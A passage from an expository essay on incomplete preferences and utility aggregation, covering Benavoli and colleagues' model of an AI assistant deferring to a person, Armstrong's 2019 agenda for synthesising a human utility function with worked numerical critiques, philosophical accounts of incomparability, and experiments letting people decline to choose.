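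Adding beliefs also changes the shape of the set. In the weight example, every weight between 0.3 and 0.6 respects all the rankings on which the two ends agree. With beliefs, compromises can fail. Suppose a holiday is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0. Maya thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 20% and values a concert at 0.2. Tom thinks the chance of rain is 80% and values the concert at 0.8. Offer them a concert ticket that is valid only if tomorrow is dry:

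- To Maya it is worth 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.
- To Tom it is worth 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.
- A mediator who splits both differences, with a 50% chance of rain and a value of 0.5, gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Maya and Tom would both rather have a 20% chance of the holiday, which is worth 0.2, than the ticket. The mediator would rather have the ticket, so the compromise overrides a preference that Maya and Tom share.

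Seidenfeld and colleagues use a theorem from their earlier work about two people who differ in both beliefs and utilities but agree on the order of at least two prizes. The only probability–utility pairs that respect all the strict preferences these people share are the two they started with. The set therefore contains no compromise between the two pairs, and the geometric argument with half-spaces no longer works. Seidenfeld and colleagues return to Szpilrajn's method and extend the ordering step by step, but each extension must also preserve their other axioms.

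For finitely many states and prizes, Nau obtains a convex set of utility functions by letting the value of a prize depend on the state. An equal mixture of Maya's and Tom's expected utilities respects all their shared preferences. It corresponds to a 50% chance of rain and a concert worth 0.68 on a wet day and 0.32 on a dry one, though neither of them thinks the weather affects the concert's value. To exclude such mixtures and keep only pairs of a probability and a utility that doesn't depend on the state, Nau needs a stronger axiom than the one that suffices for complete preferences.

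### Vectors of utilities in an AI assistant

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, apply sets of utilities to an AI system that must learn what a person wants. They list the utilities as a vector and compare vectors by dominance.

In this model, the assistant has a new option to suggest. It can carry it out, keep the status quo, or defer to the person, who then picks one of the two. The assistant's payoff is the person's utility from the outcome. Suppose first that the person has one utility function but sometimes picks the worse option by mistake. An assistant that knows her utility exactly gains nothing by deferring, since it would choose correctly and she might not. An assistant that is unsure of her utility may do better by deferring.

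The argument for vectors starts from how developers collect preference data, which usually requires annotators to pick one of two answers even when they can't compare them. Benavoli and colleagues suppose that a person with two utilities settles a forced choice by weighting them, and that the weights vary a little between occasions. Suppose the first utility is health, and its weight averages 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.1. She picks (3,1) over (1,3) whenever that weight is above 0.5, which happens about 31% of the time. She never picks (1,1) over (2,2). Benavoli and colleagues prove, using a normal approximation, that her choices look like those of someone with a single utility who makes random errors, with larger errors where there is a trade-off. An assistant that is certain of that single utility would never defer to her, even though she has made no mistakes.

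The paper concludes that people must be able to report incomparability. That is a sensible recommendation for collecting data, but the proof doesn't justify the word "requires" in the title, because the failure it shows affects an assistant with no uncertainty. An earlier result by the same authors already allows an assistant with one utility function and some uncertainty to defer to an error-prone person.

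The result for vectors is also weaker than it looks. Benavoli and colleagues claim that if the person is rational, no other action dominates deferring. But when the new option and the status quo are incomparable, deferring doesn't dominate acting either, so the assistant has no reason within the model to ask first.

For an uncertain assistant, the claim appears to be false as stated. Suppose the new option either adds 10 to the first utility and takes 1 from the second, or the reverse, with equal probability. In both cases the person can't rank it against the status quo, so by assumption she keeps the status quo. Deferring therefore changes nothing, while acting adds 4.5 to each utility on average, so acting dominates deferring. The proof applies an inequality to each utility separately, as if the person could have the better option for each utility at once. Acting also does better if the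 assistant expects each utility to rise by 1, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1, because acting then gains 1 on each and deferring gains only 0.91.

Benavoli and colleagues list utilitarianism, expected utility maximisation and Bayesian reasoning as their main assumptions. Their model also requires the assistant to share the person's goals. All 1,000 of their simulated games use a single utility function, and none uses a vector of utilities. They also illustrate, on artificial data, how a program can recover two hidden utilities from choices.

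The "non-Archimedean" part of the title concerns an instruction to shut down, which should outrank any amount of success at a task. The paper therefore ranks vectors lexicographically, as the health-first rule does, so no two vectors are incomparable. It also proves that, for a single task with finitely many options, an ordinary utility function with a large enough bonus for obeying gives the same ordering. If task scores range from 0 to 3, any bonus above 3 works. Ten such tasks need a bonus above 30, and no finite bonus is large enough for every possible number of tasks, so the paper gives obedience strict priority.

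## Building one utility function out of partial preferences

In Research Agenda v0.9 (June 2019), Armstrong aims to build a single utility function that adequately summarises what one person wants at one time. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the plan as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. The AI system does most of the inferring, but people must supply the assumptions. Armstrong thinks behaviour alone can never determine what someone wants. For example, a chess player who loses may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well.

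He doesn't think people have utility functions, but he wants to end up with one because it tends to stay the same when an AI system modifies itself and is easy to move from one system to another. He says his method constructs this function, using a few arbitrary choices, and he doesn't think there is a right one to discover. He aims for an adequate result rather than an elegant one. He put the chance that this approach leads to a safe AI at a little over 10%.

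The construction starts with short hypothetical questions that reveal a person's partial preferences. Each preference gets a weight based on how strongly the person holds it. The AI system then groups similar preferences, extends them to outcomes the person never considered, and combines them. Meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences ("I wish I were less jealous"), raise or lower the weights. The person's judgements include no exchange rates between goods, so the method has to produce all the rates that the final utility function contains.

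### From a chain to numbers

Under Armstrong's definitions, a well-behaved partial preference sorts outcomes into separate chains. His July 2019 rule spaces the utilities in each chain 2 apart and centres them on zero. A chain of four outcomes gets −3, −1, 1 and 3, and a chain of three gets −2, 0 and 2. An outcome that the preference doesn't rank against anything gets 0. The September rule, in *Toy model piece #4*, instead gives every chain a range of 1, so the utilities in a chain of m outcomes are 1/(m − 1) apart.

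Both rules space the outcomes evenly, although someone who says that more is better hasn't said that every step is worth the same. On the grid of health and wealth, the July rule gives the levels of each good the scores −3, −1, 1 and 3. If the two preferences have equal weight, each outcome scores 2 × (health + wealth) − 6. All 36 trade-offs are then settled by counting one level of health as worth one level of wealth.

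That rate comes from the number of levels. If we record wealth in half-levels, its chain has seven outcomes with steps of 2, and a full level of wealth becomes worth two levels of health. The outcome (2,1), which used to tie with (3,0), now beats it. The September rule avoids this problem, since wealth still has a range of 1 however finely we divide it, but it depends on the ends of the scale. Adding a fourth level of wealth at the top lowers the value of each level from 1/3 to 1/4, while a level of health is still worth 1/3.

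The effect is much larger with "n + 1 people is better than n people". If a village can hold up to 1,000 people and a planet up to ten billion, then under the September rule one extra person is worth 1/1,000 in the village and one ten-billionth on the planet. One more villager therefore counts for as much as ten million more people on the planet.

The July rule makes an extra person worth 2 everywhere, but centring each chain on zero gives a full village of a thousand a score of 1,000 and a planet of five billion, which is halfway along its chain, a score of 0. The village therefore outranks the planet, even though the function is built entirely from the judgement that more people are better. In the September post, Armstrong treats only differences within a chain as well defined, and he warns that extending the scaled numbers to all outcomes will fail when several preferences are combined.

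A commenter on the July post found that the comparison between chains is also sensitive to trivial details. The example has seven outcomes in two chains. A is the worst of the first chain and D the best, while the second runs from X up to Z:

| | Scores in the first chain | Scores in the second chain | Best outcome overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | A −3, B −1, C 1, D 3 | X −2, Y 0, Z 2 | D |
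| After adding X′ and X″ | A −3, B −1, C 1, D 3 | X″ −4, X′ −2, X 0, Y 2, Z 4 | Z |

X′ and X″ are copies of X that differ from it by the position of a single atom, and the person very slightly prefers X to X′ and X′ to X″. Adding them makes D and Z swap places, even though neither has changed. Giving both chains a range of 1 and centring them would keep D and Z level, but lower down, Y would then move from below C to above it.

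Armstrong answered that all the steps within one partial preference should be equally strong, so the tiny preferences among the copies belong in a separate partial preference with a very low weight. This works if the original preference ranks X, X′ and X″ as tied. If it leaves the copies out, the July rule gives them 0 while X gets −2, and the low-weight preference is too weak to make up the difference. Both copies would then rank well above X, even though the person likes X best of the three. So the reply also needs a way to identify the copies as nearly the same as X, which the scoring rule can't provide.

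Another commenter asked about someone who thinks that more social connection is better when everyone's basic needs are met, and that in extreme poverty it is better to live in a country with a good safety net. These judgements form two chains that share no outcomes, and centring gives both chains the same average. With two outcomes in each chain, poverty with a safety net scores 1, while a world where everyone's needs are met but people are rather lonely scores −1.

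Armstrong's solution was to add a third preference, for having one's needs met over extreme poverty. He pointed out that each function is only a piece of the total. This is a fair answer if the third preference has enough weight. If it compares each poor outcome with one rich outcome, it must weigh more than the other two for every world without poverty to come out ahead. With equal weights, the lonely world and the safety net tie at 0.

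### Short-range and long-range judgements

In August 2019 Armstrong looked at how scaled preferences behave when added together. He was interested in conflicts between short-range judgements, which compare neighbouring outcomes, and long-range ones, which reject the outcome of many small steps. Population ethics has a well-known example. Adding some people with lives worth living seems harmless each time, but enough additions can lead to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, which many people find repugnant.

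To keep readers' views on population out of it, he used smiles. In a population of 100, there are 101 outcomes, from nobody smiling to everybody smiling. One judgement is that more smiling is better. The other is that it gets creepy when almost everyone smiles, which he formalised as a penalty of 2 for each smile after the 94th. (He notes that the proper way to resolve this would be to ask why smiles matter and why universal smiling is creepy. Perhaps smiles matter as a sign of happiness, and universal smiling suggests that something unnatural is causing it.)

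Before adding the two functions, he put them on a common scale with the "mean-max" rule, which makes the best outcome score 1 more than the average outcome. Each smile then adds 0.02 to the total, and each smile after the 94th also subtracts about 4.8. With equal weights, the best number of smiles is 94. The aversion to creepiness is so strong on this scale that 94 would still be best if the aversion had only 1/240 of the other judgement's weight.

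Armstrong then reversed both judgements, so that smiling is bad but near-universal smiling is good. With equal weights, the best outcome is now that nobody smiles. The preference for universal smiling determines the best outcome only if its weight is at least 1.93 times that of the dislike of smiles.

Some of this asymmetry has nothing to do with the scale. Avoiding creepiness costs only six smiles, whereas reaching universal smiling means giving up all the benefit of a world without smiles. Comparing mean-max with the simpler rule that gives each function a range of 1 separates the two effects:

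| Weight the judgement about near-universal smiling needs, if the other has weight 1 | Range of 1 | Mean-max |
|---|---|---|
| To stop at 94 smiles, when it is creepy | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| To reach 100 smiles, when it is good | 1 | 1.93 |

Mean-max makes it even easier to avoid a few bad outcomes and harder to reach a few good ones. Armstrong thinks this is desirable. Avoiding one outcome leaves all the others available, so it interferes little with other judgements, whereas requiring one outcome rules out all the others.

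The size of this advantage depends on the share of listed outcomes that are bad. Suppose a judgement only divides outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable, with a gap of 1 between them before scaling. If a share p of the outcomes is unacceptable, the best outcome is p above the average, so scaling widens the gap to 1/p. The gap becomes 1,000 if one outcome in a thousand is unacceptable, and about 1 if 999 in a thousand are.

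Armstrong hopes that broad, strongly held judgements like "don't kill everyone" will steer the synthesis away from disasters. Mean-max scaling seems to give these judgements extra force, but it does so only if disasters are a small part of the list. If most possible arrangements of the universe contain no people, "don't kill everyone" gets almost no extra force, and adding more of these empty universes to the list makes it weaker.

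### Five judgements that don't add up

By September, Armstrong had found that adding scaled functions fails on a very small problem. In *Toy model piece #5* (2019), he takes five outcomes and five judgements, each judgement with a weight of 1: A over B, B over C, A over C, B over D, and B over E. Scaling each judgement gives ½ to the better outcome, −½ to the worse one and 0 to the other three.

The sum gives both A and B a score of 1. A wins two comparisons. B loses its only direct comparison with A but catches up by winning three against other outcomes. If the person also prefers B to a sixth outcome, F, B moves ahead of A. This is a bit like ranking tennis players by wins minus losses, which rewards a player for entering more tournaments against weak opponents.

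A second problem is that a redundant preference can change the gap between A and C. With only "A over B" and "B over C", A is one point above C. Adding "A over C", which already follows from the other two by transitivity, increases the gap to two points.

Armstrong's replacement treats each weight as a distance. If the person prefers H to G with weight w, then H should score w more than G. When the judgements can't all have the distances they call for, the method picks the scores that minimise the total squared error:

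minimise the sum of w × (w − (U(H) − U(G)))² over all the judgements.

He calls this quantity energy, and we can picture each judgement as a spring with a natural length of w. (If one partial preference covers many pairs, the formula uses its average error, so that it doesn't dominate just by having more pairs.) Only differences in score matter, so we can set B to 0 and solve the example by hand:

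1. D appears only in "B over D", so it can be exactly 1 below B. The same goes for E.
2. The judgements about A, B and C call for three gaps of 1, but the gap between A and C has to equal the other two gaps combined.
3. The squared error is smallest when all three gaps miss by the same amount. A is then 2/3 above B, B is 2/3 above C, and A is 4/3 above C.

| Outcome | Adding scaled functions | Least squares |
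|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2/3 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −2/3 |
| D | −1/2 | −1 |
| E | −1/2 | −1 |

A is now above B, as it should be. But C is also above D and E, although no judgement links C to either of them, directly or through a chain. Adding the functions put C below D and E, so the two methods rank C against them in opposite orders.

C comes out ahead for a strange reason. Without "A over C", least squares would give A a score of 1 and C, D and E a score of −1 each. Adding "A over C" moves C above D and E, even though it is a judgement against C and already followed from the others. Armstrong would say that its weight of 1 carries information, because it means that A is not very much better than C. That is right if people's weights measure distances. If the person only meant to agree that A is better than C, the method adds information about distance that the person didn't give.

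Treating weights as distances can also reverse a ranking that the person stated. Suppose someone slightly prefers tea to both coffee and water, each with weight 1, but strongly prefers coffee to water, with weight 3. The order is consistent, with tea first, then coffee, then water, but the strengths are not, because tea should beat water by more than coffee does. Least squares gives coffee 0, tea −2/7 and water −18/7, so coffee comes first.

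A reader of Armstrong's later robot example remarked that people struggle to use a consistent scale across several orders of magnitude and don't notice it. Mismatched strengths like these should therefore be common. One fix is to minimise the error only among functions that never rank a less preferred outcome above a more preferred one. Armstrong's July procedure for converting a single preorder had that restriction, but the September formula doesn't. Adding it back would turn the reversal in the drinks example into a tie between tea and coffee.

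The formula uses each weight both as the distance between two outcomes and as the importance of getting that distance right. Armstrong acknowledges that these could differ in other agents but thinks they generally coincide in humans. Counterexamples are easy to find. Nearly everyone is certain that $101 is better than $100 but thinks it is only slightly better. The formula would give this preference a small weight, so other judgements could easily override it.

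*Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (McGeachie, 2002) avoids contradictory distances by using no weights. However, its algorithm can take exponential time in the worst case and still has to supply the numbers that determine the trade-offs.

### Outcomes with no link between them

Armstrong's earlier method extended each partial preference to every outcome and then added the results. The newer least-squares method combines the comparisons first and fills the gaps afterwards. In a discussion of the agenda, he had said he wasn't sure partial preferences had to be made complete before combining them.

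Two outcomes are linked if a series of comparisons connects them, whatever the direction of each comparison. In the example, C and D are linked because both were compared with B. Least squares determines the difference in score between any two linked outcomes, but not between outcomes in separate linked groups, because raising or lowering every score in a linked group by the same amount doesn't change any of the errors.

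Armstrong fills this remaining gap by giving every group the same average score. If the only judgements are "A over C" and "B over D", A and B both score ½, C and D both score −½, and E, which nobody has compared with anything, scores 0. A now ranks above E, and E ranks above D.

A commenter asked for the intuition behind equal averages. In *Toy model piece #5*, Armstrong answers that no information distinguishes the groups, and that this choice behaves well when the function is added to another one that does distinguish them. The second reason is a good one, because if another preference puts one group 5 points above another on average, adding a function with equal averages leaves that difference at 5.

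The first point is weaker, because having no information about which group is better is not the same as knowing that they are equally good on average. The average also depends on which outcomes have been compared. Suppose the person adds that D is better than some new outcome F. The second group becomes a chain with B at 1, D at 0 and F at −1. B is now above A, which is still at ½, even though the person has said nothing new about A or B. Someone could therefore raise a whole group of outcomes in the final ranking just by getting the person to compare its members with something worse.

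### The robot with the conveyor belt

Armstrong put the pieces together in *Full toy model for preference learning* (2019). A robot stands in a room with four bins and a conveyor belt. Blue eggs ("bleggs") and red cubes ("rubes") arrive on the belt, which moves one square to the right at every time step and eventually carries them out of the room. The robot should put each object in the right bin, but someone trained it sloppily, so it has a jumble of partial preferences with different weights:

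| Preference | Weight for a rube | Weight for a blegg |
|---|---|---|
| Right bin over wrong bin | 20 | 17 |
| Right bin over floor | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over wrong bin | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over belt | 2 | 0 |

It also mildly dislikes any object on the belt moving one square to the right, with weight 1.

For rubes, the two comparisons with the floor imply a gap of 24 between the right bin and the wrong one, but the direct comparison gives 20. Least squares assigns 10.46 to the right bin, 0 to the floor and −10.46 to the wrong bin, for a total gap of about 21. For bleggs, the scores are 8.60, 0 and −8.60. These are sensible compromises, and they give the robot a clear reason to sort everything correctly.

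The function goes wrong on the belt. The robot's weights for bleggs are 3 lower than for rubes, which would give "floor over belt" a weight of −1 for a blegg. Weights can't be negative, so that preference disappears. No remaining preference links a blegg on the belt to a blegg anywhere else, so the equal-averages rule determines how they compare. A blegg scores 2 on the first square of the belt, then 1, 0 and −1, and −2 once it has left the room. Armstrong says the common-sense values would start at 0 and go down to −4. The function ranks a blegg at the start of the belt above a blegg on the floor, which none of the robot's preferences supports.

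Two meta-preferences then adjust the weights. One, with weight 1, is that bleggs and rubes should be treated symmetrically. It lowers the weights of the three rube preferences that involve bins by 1 and raises the weights of the corresponding blegg preferences by 1. Running least squares again gives about 9.84 for a rube in the right bin and 9.22 for a blegg, so the two values are closer but not equal. The other meta-preference, with weight 2, is that only preferences about bins should matter. It cancels the preferences about the belt, whose weights are 2 and 1, which also removes the odd belt values.

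This result is satisfying, but it depends on the robot having exactly the right meta-preference, and Armstrong chose its meta-preferences himself. A robot without it would keep the belt values. He also wrote the robot's preferences by hand, because he couldn't find a suitable agent in the machine learning literature. He included meaningless preferences between floor tiles, with a weight of 0.001, and assumed that machine learning would identify them as noise.

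A third kind of meta-preference concerns the method. The robot may think, for example, that a preference should get less weight if the strength the robot reports for it changes with the wording of the question. That would change the scores to 9 and 8.40. The final function mixes this result with the standard one, in proportions that depend on the weight of the meta-preference and a default weight for the standard method. The designers have to choose that default without guidance from the robot's preferences.

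Some preferences don't fit a weighted sum. Armstrong imagines two robots in the room, where the first wants to contribute at least as much as its partner. If its own contribution is u and the partner's is v, its utility is the smaller of 2u and u + v, though he uses a smoothed version of this rule. While the first robot is behind, extra work by the partner adds nothing to its utility and its own work counts double. Once it has caught up, both robots' work counts equally. The relative weight of the two contributions depends on who is ahead, so no fixed pair of weights could represent this preference.

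### Purple cubes and conscious minds

The agenda also requires the AI system to extend each preference to every possible universe, including ones nobody has thought about. In the toy model, purple cubes and purple eggs start to arrive. The robot could ignore them, treat a purple cube as a partial rube for a partial reward, or use the two spare bins for in-between cases. All three options fit its existing preferences equally well. Armstrong says the choice will depend on how machine learning extrapolates, on defaults, or on the robot's meta-preferences.

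Later, objects arrive that look like neither kind. Some are alive and some float. The robot can press a button to stop them coming. If it cares only about bins, it can ignore the strange objects and has no reason to press the button. A cautious robot that also dislikes letting rubes leave on the belt may press it in case some of the objects count as rubes. So the meta-preference that removed the odd belt values also removed the robot's only reason to be careful here.

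One reader of the agenda thought that extending preferences was much harder than Armstrong had suggested. Armstrong wrote that standard machine learning techniques should already be able to do this, with their usual problems. The reader values positive conscious experiences but can't tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one. More examples wouldn't help much, because we lack a theory of consciousness, and people look for one by doing philosophy. The reader suggested that we might need to understand how philosophy works before we could teach an AI system to do it.

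Armstrong agreed that machine learning couldn't do this yet. But he thought the problem belonged to an earlier stage of the agenda, symbol grounding, which works out what the concepts in a person's head refer to. His approach to that stage relies on a concept's "web of connotations", the other concepts that normally accompany it. Someone who prefers "natural" products, for example, usually associates them with health, tradition and not polluting. Those ideas still make sense in worlds where "natural" no longer does, so they can be used to extend the preference to those worlds.

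Moving the problem to another stage doesn't make it easier. Connotations work for "natural" because health and pollution are probably what the person cared about in the first place. For conscious experience, the usual connotations are things like having a brain, reacting to injury and talking about feelings. Armstrong's method of grounding relies on these going together, as they do in everyday life. But a computer program can talk about its feelings without having a brain or reacting to injury, and we can't tell from the connotations which of these matters. The agenda does reduce the weight of preferences about extreme situations, which makes mistakes less harmful. But if such minds could exist in huge numbers, whether they are conscious may matter more than everything else in the function.

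A similar exchange followed *Ultra-simplified research agenda* (2019), where Armstrong argues that designers will have to give AI systems a human theory of mind deliberately, because people use theirs by instinct and can't easily spell it out. A commenter replied that people also recognise cats by instinct, and that general learning methods do it better than anything built specially for cats. Armstrong was willing to believe that the same could happen with theory of mind, given the right training data, but said this wouldn't solve the problem of underdefined preferences. A good enough model of a person could predict what they would say about a strange new kind of mind, but if they have no settled view, it could accurately predict only that they don't know.

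Armstrong's more general defence is that even a poor approximation of the right utility function would avoid most terrible outcomes. He imagines an AI system that ends all meaningful human relationships because they sometimes cause pain. People can easily see that nobody wants this, so a very intelligent system could see it too. The same reader objected that the procedure for building the function seemed separate from the AI system, so the system's intelligence couldn't guarantee that the procedure was sound. Armstrong replied that the system would be approximating an ideal version of the procedure. His argument therefore assumes that the ideal version is a good definition of what people want. That version still needs a rule for scaling chains and placing unlinked groups.

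He returned to the construction in April 2021 with *A possible preference algorithm*, which refers back to the robot example and the September definition of a partial preference. By the following year he was working on the extension problem itself, which AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) describes as taking a concept an AI system already has and extending it sensibly to different situations. Its examples are the concept of mass after learning about special relativity, and whether some novel combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog. Physicists could use experiments to find out which extension of "mass" was useful, but a person deciding whether their concern for conscious experience covers a new kind of mind has no comparable test.

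## Telling incomparability from indifference and ignorance

Armstrong's least-squares method gives unlinked groups of outcomes the same average score, which in effect treats a missing comparison as a tie. But suppose a woman has never ranked (3,1), with health at 3 and wealth at 1, against (1,3). She may think the two are equally good, she may have a ranking that nobody, including her, has discovered yet, or she may have no ranking at all.

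Each case calls for a different completion. If she ranks outcomes by a weighted average, a tie between (3,1) and (1,3) fixes the weight on health at 0.5, which is enough to rank all 120 pairs on the grid. An undiscovered ranking calls for more questions and, until she answers them, probabilities over the possible completions. If there is no ranking, more questions won't uncover one, and anyone who fills the gap is deciding for her. Recording that gap as a tie would attribute to her an exchange rate between health and wealth that she never stated.

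### A slight improvement

The usual way to tell equality from incomparability is the small-improvement argument. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, apply it to someone choosing between bowling and a picnic, who then learns that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents. The argument runs:

1. Neither the picnic at the new fare nor bowling is better than the other.
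2. The picnic at the old fare is better than the picnic at the new fare.
3. The picnic at the old fare is still not better than bowling.
4. If two options are equally good, anything better than one of them is better than the other.
5. So the picnic at the new fare and bowling are not equally good.

Premise 4 follows from the definition of equality that Bales and colleagues adapt from the philosopher John Broome. Two options are equal if neither is better and every third option compares with both in the same way. Premise 2 is an ordinary other-things-equal comparison. Premises 1 and 3 are the ones open to dispute. Bales and colleagues also support them with a harder case, in which someone can save either their mother from a flood or their father from an avalanche, but not both. The government offers free grief counselling only to relatives of flood victims. The counselling is worth having,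 but it hardly settles which parent to save.

Incomparability also persists after a small improvement when a person has a range of weights. The person whose weight on health, a, lies between 0.3 and 0.6 can't rank (3,1) against (1,3). If the first outcome improves slightly to (3.1,1), its score minus that of (1,3) is 4.1a − 2. This runs from −0.77 to 0.46, so the outcomes are still incomparable. They stay incomparable as long as health in the first outcome is between about 2.33 and 5.67. Someone with a weight of exactly 0.5 is indifferent between (3,1) and (1,3), so they would prefer (3.1,1) to (1,3).

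A single utility function can produce this pattern if people notice a difference in utility only when it exceeds a threshold, an old model described in *Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018). Let the threshold be 1, and let the plain picnic be worth 0, bowling 0.6 and an improved picnic 1.2. The person notices that the improved picnic beats the plain one but notices no difference between bowling and either picnic. Under this model, two noticeable improvements in a row add more than 2 to the picnic's utility, so they must make it noticeably better than bowling. If a third and a fourth improvement still don't settle the choice, as seems likely in the case of the parents, a limited ability to notice differences doesn't explain the pattern.

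### Why the improvement fails to decide

According to premises 1 and 3, neither option is better. This is a stronger claim than saying the person can't tell which is better, and philosophers disagree about whether it is justified.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argues that two options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equal. He takes the mark of this to be that slightly improving one option does not make it better than the other. His best argument is that some goods partly consist in a refusal to price them, so a person who would give up a friend's company for the right sum has not understood what friendship is. Ruth Chang objects that refusing to trade may only show that friendship ranks far above money, which is itself a comparison. She also points out that different kinds of value are often easy to compare. Mozart, for example, was a more creative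 artist than a talentless sculptor.

Chang builds her own view, parity, on that last example. She imagines the bad sculptor improving a little at a time until he is as good as Michelangelo. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she argues that no such small improvement could make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart, who is comparable to the bad sculptor, must also be comparable to Michelangelo. But a small-improvement argument shows that neither is better and that they aren't equal. She concludes that two things can compare in a fourth way, by being "on a par".

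Her chain of small steps looks like the paradox of the heap, where removing one grain never seems to matter. Her principle also fails under the range of weights. The outcome (2.3,1) is worse than (1,3) for every permitted weight, while (2.4,1) is better for some weights and worse for others. A defender of parity could reply that (2.4,1) and (1,3) are on a par rather than incomparable. A relation that records only "at least as good as" can't settle which label is right, and Bales and colleagues treat parity and incomparability alike.

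In *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997), Broome explains the zone where we can't rank two options by arguing that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is. It is hard to believe that (1,3) stops being better than (h,1) at one exact level of health h, so the edge of the zone must be blurred. But at a blurred edge, it is plainly false that (h,1) is better and not plainly false that (1,3) is. Broome thinks this asymmetry makes (1,3) better, which would put the pair outside the zone. So a zone of true incomparability couldn't have a blurred edge, and he concludes that the whole zone is vague.

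Critics such as Erik Carlson reject the step from the asymmetry to "better". Chang instead objects that someone torn between two careers who settles the matter by stipulation leaves a real question unanswered, whereas we lose nothing by stipulating whether a borderline bald man counts as bald.

Accounts of vagueness and incommensurability can use the same set of weights and still differ on whether a sentence is true. One example is "either (3,1) is better, or (1,3) is better, or they are equal". Every weight makes this sentence true, so the usual treatment of vagueness counts it as true even though nobody can say which of the three parts holds, while Raz counts it as false.

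The simplest explanation is that there is an answer but the person doesn't know it, perhaps because she has never lived either life. This explanation needs no new relation, and it fits the fact that people facing hard choices look for more information. But uncertain people can still take averages. If every weight between 0.4 and 0.6 is equally likely, the average is 0.5, so (3,1) and (1,3) tie in expectation, and 0.1 of extra health breaks the tie. Uncertainty therefore explains why she can't say which outcome is better, but not why she still has no preference after a slight improvement, unless her probabilities are imprecise too. Chang adds that the same pattern occurs when someone compares a cup of coffee with a cup of tea after just tasting both.

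Each of the four explanations probably applies to some people. They differ most in what they imply for a system that asks questions, because uncertainty should shrink as the person learns more, while the other three need not shrink.

### Letting people decline to choose

Experiments usually record choices, and a person who has no ranking of the options still chooses one when told to. Economists have therefore tried letting participants avoid choosing.

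Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, recruited 639 people online to compare gambles that depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble, for instance, paid $11 if it was a verb and $9 if it wasn't. For each of 50 comparisons, participants chose one of four answers: the first gamble ranks higher, the second does, they rank exactly the same, or "I don't know how I rank" them. An algorithm used these answers to predict what each person would choose in another question, and they were paid based on that prediction. The algorithm ignored "don't know" answers, so people had a reason to give one only when they didn't want it to infer anything from that comparison.

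Thirty-nine percent of participants answered "don't know" at least once. Participants gave this answer in only 2.1% of comparisons with one reference gamble and 3.3% with the other, and no one gave it more than 17 times. They also distinguished it from indifference. When asked to compare a gamble with itself, 93% called it a tie and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. Participants tended to answer "don't know" for gambles with very different payoffs and to call ties for similar ones.

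Separating a missing ranking from ignorance was harder. Nielsen and Rigotti could rule out ignorance about the odds as the main cause, because 37% of new participants who were told the exact probabilities still said at least once that they didn't know. But this result doesn't rule out ignorance of one's own attitude to risk. In a further test with 200 people, which hid some payoffs and expressed others as algebra, 76% said they didn't know. Nielsen and Rigotti take this as a sign that people use the answer sincerely. It also shows that people give the same answer when they lack information or haven't worked out the arithmetic.

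Other experiments charge people for avoiding a decision. In Danan and Ziegelmeyer's *Are preferences incomplete?* (2006), people could postpone a choice between a gamble and a sure amount to a later session, and some did so even at a small cost. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues gave students at St Andrews 26 menus, each with two to five real headsets that had similar prices but different strengths. One group had to choose every time. The other could answer "I'm not choosing now", which cost £1 in one experiment and 50p in another if that menu later counted. According to Nielsen and Rigotti, 35% deferred. Choices made by the group that could defer were generally more consistent than those of the group that had to choose.

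People with complete preferences may still defer a choice if they expect to learn something first. In the £1 experiment, participants could try the headsets before the final decision, so they may have paid the fee for information. The 50p experiment removed that benefit. Costa-Gomes and colleagues borrow Amartya Sen's distinction between "tentative" incompleteness, which comes from limited information, and "assertive" incompleteness, which comes from unresolved conflicts of value. They accept that deferral alone can't identify incomplete preferences. The gain in consistency is also ambiguous, since people with complete rankings who make mistakes on close calls would look more consistent too if they could skip them.

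A third design lets participants leave the decision to chance. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, offered a €15 prize for drawing a ball of the right colour. Participants chose between an urn with a known mix of red and black balls and an urn with an unknown mix. They made this choice 21 times, with the number of red balls in the known urn falling from 100 to zero in steps of five. Each time, they could let a fair random device pick the urn. A person who attaches one definite value to the unknown urn should be indifferent in at most one of these choices, yet about half the participants used the device more than once. When the choice was between a known gamble and a sure payment, hardly anyone used it more than once.

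Some people may like to randomise because it reduces their exposure to the unknown urn. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, ran a second test on the people who had shown the pattern. About half of them behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, a third as if they liked randomising, and the rest fitted both descriptions. Roughly a quarter of all participants were therefore clear cases of incompleteness. *Difficult Decisions* addresses the same problem by working out limits on the choices that very general kinds of complete preference could produce. In its data, choices that break the standard theory usually break these wider limits too.

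The two research teams seem to disagree about the source of the gaps. Cettolin and Riedl find them almost only when the odds are unknown, whereas Nielsen and Rigotti find them about equally often whether or not the odds are known. The results may be compatible, because if people are undecided in about 3% of comparisons with known odds, they will be undecided in fewer than one row out of 21 on average.

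Much also depends on how easy it is to decline. Nielsen and Rigotti compare their result with earlier ones:

| What participants could do instead of choosing | Share who did it |
|---|---|
| Say "I do not know", after which the experimenter chose for them | about 10% |
| Pay to defer the choice of a headset | 35% |
| Say "I don't know how I rank" two gambles, at no cost | 39% |
| Randomise over a range of sure amounts | 50–75% |
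| Mark rows of a price list as "not sure", but still name a switching point | 87% |

The tasks differ in other ways too, so the table can't give a single rate of incompleteness. It does suggest that a large minority of people will report some gaps in their preferences when the task lets them.

### Easy rankings and observed choices

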